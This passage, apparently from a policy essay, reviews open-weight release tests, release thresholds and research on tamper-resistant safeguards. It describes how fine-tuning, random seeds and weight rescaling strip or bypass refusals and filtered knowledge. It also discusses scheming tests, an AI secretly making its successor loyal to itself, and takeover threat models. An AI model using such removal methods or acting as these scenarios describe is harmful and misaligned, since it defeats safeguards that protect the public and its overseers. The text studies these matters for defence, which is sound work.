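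To increase gpt-oss's biology capabilities, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. In four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, a closed OpenAI model, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, an open model. In OpenAI's four internal tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and it fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

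Training for hacking achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, and the difference was within the margin of error. No model, altered or not, got through any of the simulated computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker could feasibly make that many attempts against a copy of some software, but they would be conspicuous against a live system.

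Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already public, because they didn't alter the rival open models in the same way. They may also have understated what a real adversary could do, since their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try adding back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

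Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a broader but less aggressive set of tests on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on July 31, 2026, describes the company's internal tests of dangerous knowledge, tool use and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organizations also examined Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. It found that these copies offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open models.

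Removing a model's refusals is a milder intervention than months of training in attack skills, but the gpt-oss results suggest that it can reveal a lot, because most of that model's gains in biology came from losing its refusals and using the browser. Inkling's margin is harder to judge because Thinking Machines published conclusions without scores.

### Why open models get lower thresholds

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each chose their own standard. Tse and colleagues propose a general one, which would have developers set thresholds by considering four things together:

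- the deployment environment, meaning where people run the model and who oversees it
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do without its safeguards
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover

A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from its deployment environment, threat sources, and capabilities exceeds what society can absorb. Open weights increase the risk from all three. The model could be deployed anywhere from a hospital to a private server with no oversight. Threat sources range from people who copy published tricks to well-funded teams, and the developer can't give one group access while excluding another. The relevant capability is the most that the best-equipped team could extract from the model, whereas a closed developer can assess the system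 as it intends to run it.

Suppose, for illustration, that society can tolerate one success for every 1,000 attempts to misuse a model. If the provider of a closed model blocks 95% of attempts, up to 2% of the rest can succeed without exceeding that rate. For an open model, which has no provider to block attempts, the limit is 0.1%. It should arguably be lower still, since a model without account checks will probably attract more attempts.

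The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for stripped copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, restrict access, or host the model while deciding |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release |

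Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because an open developer can't count on identity checks, filters and monitoring, and has to put most of its protections in place before release. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, society has to rely on its own defenses.

Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgment across the four dimensions and give no formula for combining them. This reflects the limits of the evidence, but it gives a developer that wants to publish plenty of room to decide that release is acceptable. Resilience is especially awkward because the framework refers to the society that receives the model, while weights posted online reach every society at once, including those least able to cope.

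### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, had already delayed the release of a model's weights on safety grounds. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on August 14, 2026, Z.AI warned that GLM-5.3 was highly capable at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened wider access through its own service, and then it released the weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

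Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports scores on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-defended software. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, scored 78.0%.

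That jump is a problem for release tests. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. A year later, Z.AI more than doubled a model's score through extra training alone, and GLM-5.2's weights were already public. Few outsiders could match Z.AI's effort, but a test that only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have missed most of the capability its weights could gain from further training.

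Z.AI used the delay partly to add protections. Baptista and Chen, reporting on the launch, describe screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. Critics told them these protections would be harder to enforce after release. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result is not surprising, and an attacker with the weights could remove the refusals anyway.

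The main benefit of Z.AI's two-week delay was probably that it gave defenders time. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks isn't long to repair that many. Z.AI also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. Thinking Machines, by contrast, thinks that no stage should lead automatically to the next and that a developer should widen access only when the evidence supports it. A fixed delay is useful to defenders, but it works as a threshold only if a bad test result can stop the release.

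Thinking Machines describes several ways to give access to a model without publishing its weights. A provider can let customers fine-tune the model with their own data and methods while keeping the weights on its own machines, and can let vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals. The company argues that hosted fine-tuning retains most of the benefits of openness, while the provider can still monitor users and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the service does show that a provider can withhold weights and still let others adapt a model.

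### When another developer publishes anyway

One company's restraint may achieve little if another releases an equally capable model. A partial test came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Within about five months, Fasano and colleagues described similar abilities in GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. Anthropic's limited release had still given defenders a head start, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

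The value of such a delay depends on the danger. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within months. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defenses take years. A five-month delay would do little against that, so a limit on virology models works only if all developers follow it and continue to do so.

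Keeping dangerous models closed gets harder as more developers become able to build them. Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping such a model closed. The chance that all of them do is about 73% with three developers and about 35% with ten. These odds are much better than those of a plan that requires thousands of deployers to use safeguards, but they worsen every year if Yudkowsky is right that ever weaker actors will catch up.

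People who favor thresholds therefore also ask for international agreement. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it serves China's interests too. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point by noting that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation. This precedent is encouraging for virology but weaker for hacking, where governments want the capability for themselves and Z.AI presents wide access as a help to small security teams.

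### A baseline that keeps rising

Once another developer has published an equally dangerous model, a developer that has withheld its weights has an obvious reason to release them, because withholding them prevents very little. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this argument when it released Inkling. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but repeated over many releases it can justify almost any level of danger. If each new model is only 5% more dangerous than the best one already available, every developer can truthfully say that it added little, yet after 15 releases the danger has roughly doubled.

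GLM-5.3 shows how the baseline moves. Kimi K3, the leading open model when GLM-5.3 arrived, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, so a developer that compared its model with Kimi K3 would have had to explain a score of 50%. After GLM-5.3's release, the same score looks unremarkable, although nobody had to decide that it was safe.

Wallace and colleagues considered the added risk from gpt-oss to be small, even though the altered model was generally the strongest of the open models they compared on biology. They also checked the model against a fixed limit, OpenAI's "High" level, and warned that a series of releases could reach that level even if no single release was a large step. Thinking Machines agrees that matching existing models isn't sufficient, and expects its judgment to change as its models approach the frontier. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

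A fixed limit stops the gradual increase in what developers are willing to release, but it looks pointless once a competitor has crossed it. It would therefore have to bind every capable developer before the first dangerous release, and there may be little time to agree on one. Wallace and colleagues thought in 2025 that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. They concluded that safe releases would then probably need new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

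## The case for safeguards that survive release

A method that stopped people from training a released model for certain tasks would make its safeguards harder to remove. Today a deployer can undo safety training for almost nothing. If removing the safeguards cost nearly as much as training a new model, hardly anyone would do it, and most deployers would keep them because they came with the download. Adoption would then depend mainly on the few developers who release weights.

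Safeguards that survive release are the most direct reply to the argument against relying on universal adoption, because nobody could decline them once the weights were public. This approach covers only safeguards stored in the weights, not filters or monitoring. But it would help both when people remove safeguards on purpose and when businesses accidentally weaken them while fine-tuning.

### Counting updates

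Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard when one holds the weights. Researchers usually count it in updates to the weights, or in the computing power those updates use. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it as a recovery time:

recovery time = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

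Here θₜ is the weights after t updates, L is the average loss on examples of the behavior the attacker wants back, and ε is a loss low enough to count as success. The attacker trains the released weights further, and the recovery time is the number of updates before the model is good enough at the forbidden task. If the attack never succeeds, the recovery time is infinite.

Recovery time for the same model can vary greatly with the data, step size or training software used in the attack. A developer who promises that recovery will take at least 10,000 updates is therefore claiming that no attack covered by the promise is faster, including attacks nobody has tried. Tests can reveal that a safeguard is weak, but they cannot fully confirm such a claim because they cannot cover every possible attack.

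*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluating the durability of safeguards with rating safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is much more useful to a buyer than a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" because it specifies the tools and the time.

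Tamper resistance is also worth increasing only up to a point. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, points out that an attacker will stop trying to break a safeguard once it is cheaper to train an equivalent model from scratch. The essay adds that the highest achievable resistance may be well below this level. Training a whole model means paying to train on huge amounts of text unrelated to weapons, while an attacker who fine-tunes may need only the relevant part.

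### Training against simulated attacks

One way to make a safeguard last is to attack it during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method for doing this called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR starts with a finished model and first adds a conventional safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

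Then the rehearsals begin. The training program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 updates, as an attacker would, and checks how much the copy has recovered. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. In the main experiments it did this 750 times, drawing on several kinds of attack, while trying to keep this sum as small as possible:

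total loss = a × (recovery after a simulated attack) + b × (damage to general abilities)

The constants a and b set the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, the program could succeed by ruining the model.

Whether a safeguard withstands an attack depends heavily on how recovery is measured during training. An earlier approach trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply for the first few updates and then fell, so an attacker who kept training still succeeded. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead trains the model so that the attacked copy is as uncertain as possible about the next word, which worked throughout the 64 updates.

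Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) tested TAR on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not hazardous itself. Random guessing would give a score of 25%. The table gives the results from the conference version of their paper, averaged over 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other subjects.

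| Subject | Score without TAR | Score with TAR, after attack | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The best rival method let the biosecurity score climb back to 61.3%, so TAR looks like a big improvement. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. This alignment tax affects every user, including the great majority with no interest in weapons. A developer that accepted it would lose customers to any rival that didn't.

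The averages also overstate the strength of the defense, since an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. In biosecurity, six of the 26 attacks brought the score above 50%, and one reached 68%, almost as high as without TAR. If a single success could start a pandemic, planning should be based on the 68% result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the method was less reliable against lighter forms of fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in training.

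TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

### From "thousands" to "hundreds"

In the abstract of the August 2024 version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues promised safeguards that attackers could not remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning" (a step is one update to the model's weights). They reported tests against 28 simulated adversaries and attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and called tamper resistance a tractable problem. In the 2025 version, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds", used a default attack of 500 steps, and concluded in the abstract that progress was possible.

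The durability study by Qi, Wei and colleagues came out in December 2024, between the two versions of the TAR paper. Its team included several of the researchers who had shown that ten examples could remove safety training. The 2025 version of the TAR paper cites the study and thanks five of its authors for useful discussions, which suggests but doesn't prove that their work is why the later version claims less.

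Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times and changed only the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. The defense failed for some seeds.

Qi and colleagues found the same with RepNoise, a defense that Rosati had helped develop. It pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions toward random noise. Its creators reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi's team could reproduce the published results when the examples came in a fixed order. When they shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs at two of the learning rates was almost as harmful as the original Llama 2 chat model, which had no such defense.

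Random variation like this favors the attacker, who can try any number of times, while the developer gets only one attempt, at release. If each run has only a 20% chance of breaking a safeguard, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of breaking it at least once.

Other small changes made the defenses much less effective, including running the same attack with different software, slightly changing the training settings and using a new prompt format in the final test. Qi and colleagues allow that such defenses may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions may do better. They object to broad claims based on narrow tests, because a policymaker who reads those claims may permit a release that the tests don't justify.

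Common tests should help with this. TamperBench, from February 2026, applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 models, so a defense is less likely to look strong just because its makers chose the attacks. *TamperTest* measures safety and general ability throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after, which shows whether a safeguard weakens gradually or fails suddenly. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that some hardened models also failed without any retraining, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test.

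### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and RepNoise both try to block access to harmful knowledge that the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the pretraining data so that the model would learn less of it.

Their filter used a list of key terms that another AI model drew from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. A program searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to be flagged and were kept. The stricter version discarded everything else. For the last phase of training, the milder version added a small classifier that read the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

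O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They saw no loss from filtering on tests of unrelated abilities. Before testing biology, they dropped WMDP questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them for 10,000 updates on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as the best earlier defenses. They also held up under harmless training, which matters for well-meaning deployers. The same amount of training on ordinary Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defense that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material.

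The attack's ten thousand updates took about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs), or 34 GPU-hours. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the likely cost at about $200. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of the same size for about 20,000 GPU-hours each, which they price at $35,000. So the filter has survived an attack that cost well under 1% of retraining. Breaking it completely could cost a good deal more, but the attack didn't establish how much. The hope was that removal would cost nearly as much as training a new model, and this result is far from showing that.

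O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 updates can probably manage several thousand. They think attackers may be limited by data instead. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, a thousand times the estimated cost of the computing. That material is a fairly harmless stand-in for data on real weapons, which would presumably be harder to assemble. This seems to be the best argument for filtering, although it rests on an untested guess about attackers' access to data.

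Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given after release. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They note that a person who can find the text could simply read it, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about one abstract, but it is less reassuring when a model can search thousands of papers and combine their findings.

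O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. At best, this slightly slowed recovery, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the subject, and so better at guessing.

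### A challenge to the 10,000 updates

A model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it quickly. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that has a single weight, a. Its input x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x, and its output is a × x. If the developer releases it with a = 0, the output is always zero and carries no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. With a step size of 1, the model's recovery time is therefore one update, which moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

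Models that behave identically can also learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product of two weights, u and v. The product is 1 when both weights are 1, and also when u is 4 and v is ¼, so no test of the released models' answers could tell them apart. But a small training update changes the product at a rate proportional to u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second, so the second model starts learning about eight times as fast.

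Large language models contain many weights that combine in this way. Rosati and colleagues therefore rescaled the published filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which changed how fast the models learned but not their outputs. They trained four versions for 293 updates on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and held back another 100 for testing. The table shows averages over three runs, except the last column, which shows the median.

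| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling closed the whole gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions, and 8.7 of the 14.7 points (about three fifths) on the held-out questions. The last row may be the most troubling for claims of tamper resistance, because an unfiltered model with its knowledge intact looked more resistant than the filtered one after a change that an attacker could easily reverse.

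Rosati and colleagues describe the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* as "simply artifacts" of how the researchers had represented the model. Their own results don't fully support that claim. The filtered model stayed six points behind the unfiltered one on held-out questions, which are the better measure of recovered knowledge because a model can memorize the questions it trains on. Rosati and colleagues also never sped up the unfiltered model. An attacker could, and that might restore some of the gap.

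The experiment was also small, with three runs per model and 293 updates instead of 10,000, and it used a simple training method that many attackers wouldn't choose. There were only 100 held-out questions, so each one counts for a full percentage point. The attack trained the models on quiz questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had used scientific text, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and say that filtering can still be useful.

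Still, the general point holds. A similar effect appeared in a very small language model from which researchers had tried to erase two categories of news. Rescaling cut the number of updates needed for recovery from 280 to 25, though in a single run. Even if a model doesn't know something, a developer can't claim that an attacker will need 10,000 updates to recover it without also showing that no simple preparation speeds up the attack, because that figure describes one kind of attack on one form of the weights.

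### Teaching good conduct earlier

Casper and colleagues found that filtering affects a model's conduct much less than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that the difference comes from how many documents a behavior depends on. The steps of a laboratory method appear in a small part of the training data, so a filter can catch most of them. Insults and a willingness to obey don't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn them from almost any text.

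Tice and colleagues added examples of AI behaving well to the training data instead of removing examples of it behaving badly, a method they call alignment pretraining. Ordinary training data contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict such text may also learn to predict the same behavior from itself. The researchers generated documents, ranging from news reports to science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing. These made up about 1% of the training data.

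To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. On questions whose scenarios resembled the added documents, the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with those documents did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing discussion of AI from the training data helped less, lowering the 45% rate to 31%.

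The advantage remained after Tice and colleagues gave every model the same instruction and safety training, which is the usual next stage for developers. When each was told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four points. Generating a billion tokens of examples cost only about $500. Adding half that amount at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding examples throughout, so a developer could apply the method to a base model it already has.

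Tice and colleagues trained the finished models further on about 728 million tokens of programming exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the models' behavior barely changed. This is encouraging for businesses that fine-tune in good faith, because ordinary safety training often affects little beyond the first few words of a response and can easily wear off. The result doesn't show whether the good behavior would survive a hostile deployer.

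When Tice and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The ones with good examples in their pretraining did no better than the rest. One model, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, recommended absolute censorship. If narrow bad advice can do this, training directly against a model's good conduct would presumably do at least as much damage.

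The questions were also easy. Each offered a plainly good action and a plainly bad one, and GPT-5.2 chose the bad one less than 1% of the time. These results can't show how a more capable model would act over a long task with tools and real consequences. Some are also hard to explain. For example, a model that Tice and colleagues trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI behaved better after safety training than the ordinary model did.

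The evidence that safeguards last is much stronger for withholding knowledge than for instilling good conduct. The filtering experiments and TAR's biosecurity scores concern knowledge, and filtering plausibly still makes an attacker work harder, even after the work by Qi, Rosati and their colleagues. On conduct, RepNoise failed under repeated attack, TAR achieved little, and alignment pretraining held up only when the new training was harmless.

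Many harms require no rare knowledge. A model that cannot explain how to make a virus more transmissible may be of little use to a terrorist. But a fraudster mostly needs fluent writing, which no developer will filter out of the training data, and hacking uses many of the skills that make a model good at programming. For these uses, safety depends on the model refusing to help, and refusal is the safeguard that current methods are worst at preserving.

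### What three years of protection would cost

Even a strong safeguard gets cheaper to break over time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together these would cut training costs by a factor of 4.2 a year. A model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years, which would also lower the maximum useful level of tamper resistance.

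The essay considers how much removing a safeguard would have to cost today for the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improves, the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, or about 2.7 over three years, so removal would have to cost about $27,000 today. If methods improve as well, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, or about 74 over three years, so removal would have to cost about $740,000. The attack on *Deep Ignorance* cost $200, far below both figures.

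Larger models might be harder to tamper with, if only because each update costs more. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes this with a formula:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

C is the cost of removal for a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and k describes how quickly the cost grows with size. Suppose C₀ is $200 for a 7-billion-parameter model. If k is 1, so that cost grows in proportion to size, removal would cost $20,000 for a 700-billion-parameter model, which is a little below the easier target and far below the harder one. For a 70-billion-parameter model, k would have to be at least 2.1 for the cost to reach even the easier target.

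The essay reports finding no published measurements of k for any safeguard. k could well be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can work out more of the missing material from related subjects. AI agents can also do more and more of the engineering, so attackers need less skill than before.

These figures are rough, and the $200 starting point is probably too low because it covers only computing, not data, and refers to an attack that the filtered models largely withstood. But $10,000 is a small sum for anyone who can also pay for a laboratory. The essay concludes that such safeguards are best seen as a way to gain time for other defenses. On present evidence, even that would take improvements of a hundredfold or more, or a favorable k.

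### The developer still has to use it

Even a method that made removing safeguards as expensive as retraining would protect only the models whose developers used it. Filtering has the best chance of wide use because it costs little and has not visibly harmed other abilities, but developers have to do it before pretraining and can't add it to a finished model. TAR works on finished models but makes them noticeably worse. Some developers already release models with weak safeguards, and they seem unlikely to adopt methods that add expense or weaken the model unless a law or a customer requires it.

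New methods cannot protect older models, because their weights are already public. Even O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones for comparison, which is harmless because both kinds are weak. Anyone who wants the knowledge that was filtered out can use the best unprotected model available. A lasting safeguard therefore helps only with abilities that no unprotected open model has, and a single developer can remove that benefit by releasing an equally capable model without the safeguard.

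## The case that safety does not need every deployer

Some people accept that unsafe AI will be running somewhere but think the world can cope as long as the most capable systems are safe. They reject the first premise of the argument against relying on universal adoption, that safety requires every deployer to take part. They expect models stripped of their safeguards to do some harm, but think stronger and safer systems can warn of attacks, detect them and limit the damage.

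### Six months of warning

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, relies on this reasoning when he argues that aligned closed models would have about six months to prepare the world for a takeover attempt by open ones. He says closed models have held this lead for several years and expects it to last, but he gives no argument for his view that defenders would keep the advantage afterwards.

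He adds that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the big companies haven't created a safe situation that open-weight hobbyists could spoil. That is a reason to worry less about open weights in particular, but not to feel safe, because six months of advice from a misaligned closed model could be worse than no advice.

He worries more about criminals and terrorists. To deal with them, he relies on governments reacting to early attacks, because he thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but respond strongly after one happens. He would therefore save political effort for dangers where the first incident would come too late for a response to help, such as takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doesn't count hacking among these dangers, because he expects billions of dollars in damage to lead to a ban on open weights long before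 the internet collapses.

Alexander is less sure about bioterrorism, but he notes that most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median non-state attack listed by Wikipedia killed nobody. He also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so he thinks a small attack will come first and governments will panic.

Alexander admits that AI could progress so fast that nobody attempts an attack between the time it makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them 1,000 times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. If attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one during that period is about 89% if effectiveness doubles every six months, and about 31% if it doubles every month. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would raise these chances, and thinks hacking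 alone would probably alert people to the danger.

But a ban after the first attack would come too late for the models people had already downloaded, some of which might be much more dangerous than the one used. Governments also may not react as he expects. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Yudkowsky points out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

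### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano offers a more general reason to think that a minority of unsafe AIs need not be fatal. He borrows an idea from game theory. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI can do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or technology, so that people can decide later how to use it.

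Suppose unaligned AIs start with 1% of the world's resources and aligned AIs with 99%. If the assumption holds, the unaligned AIs end up with about 1% of the influence over the future. In that case, a deployer who declines the safeguards does harm in proportion to the resources its AIs control, and premise 1 is false.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reply to the post, groups many of them by cause:

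- Some goals are easier to pursue. Developers can more easily train an AI toward a goal they can check, such as profit, than toward a good life for everyone. The same is true of building institutions, and allies can more easily agree on a simple goal.
- People are fragile. Some human values require living people who can work out what they want, and an opponent can kill or manipulate them. An AI that only wants more computers has no such weakness.
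- People can be won over. While humans still matter to the outcome, goals that are easy to argue for have an advantage.
- Conflicts are not zero-sum. Someone who threatens to destroy what others value may extract concessions far beyond their own share of resources.

The last exception matters most for open weights. A small group with a pandemic virus could hold the other 99% to ransom, so safety again depends on the least careful deployer.

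The researcher Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and that unaligned AIs could take advantage of this. People may also be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that users needn't choose the strategy themselves, because they could ask an AI to acquire flexible influence on their behalf and keep them in control of it.

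He also conceded that even after researchers understand alignment, plenty of people may not bother with it, or may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The 1% in the example could therefore grow through careless choices, without the unaligned AIs winning any contest.

### Using the delay to adapt

The lead that the best models have over widely available ones is useful only if somebody acts on it. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this lead an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that terrorists could use AI to do catastrophic harm, but thinks trying to keep dangerous models from them indefinitely, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would fail.

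Her reason is that the cost of the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments can try to track the few clusters at the frontier. But to stop anyone from ever developing a model with a given level of skill in virology, they would have to monitor a growing number of people, and they would succeed less and less often.

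Toner's buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. Both earlier forecasts and later release can therefore lengthen it. If experts can use tests to predict what closed models will be able to do six months ahead, and open models match closed ones six months after that, defenders have a year. She suggests using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop broader vaccines and help power and water companies improve their cybersecurity. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

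*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that certain people have certain AI capabilities and looks for ways to reduce the resulting harm. Its running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to its files.

| Type of measure | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Fewer attempts | Make staff contact details harder to find |
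| Defence | Fewer successes | Train staff, and limit who can open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Less damage from each success | Plant false documents among the real ones |

If a society halves the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success, total harm falls to an eighth of its original level, because the three reductions multiply. None of them requires any deployer to keep a safeguard on, so they are a direct alternative to universal adoption for harms like fraud.

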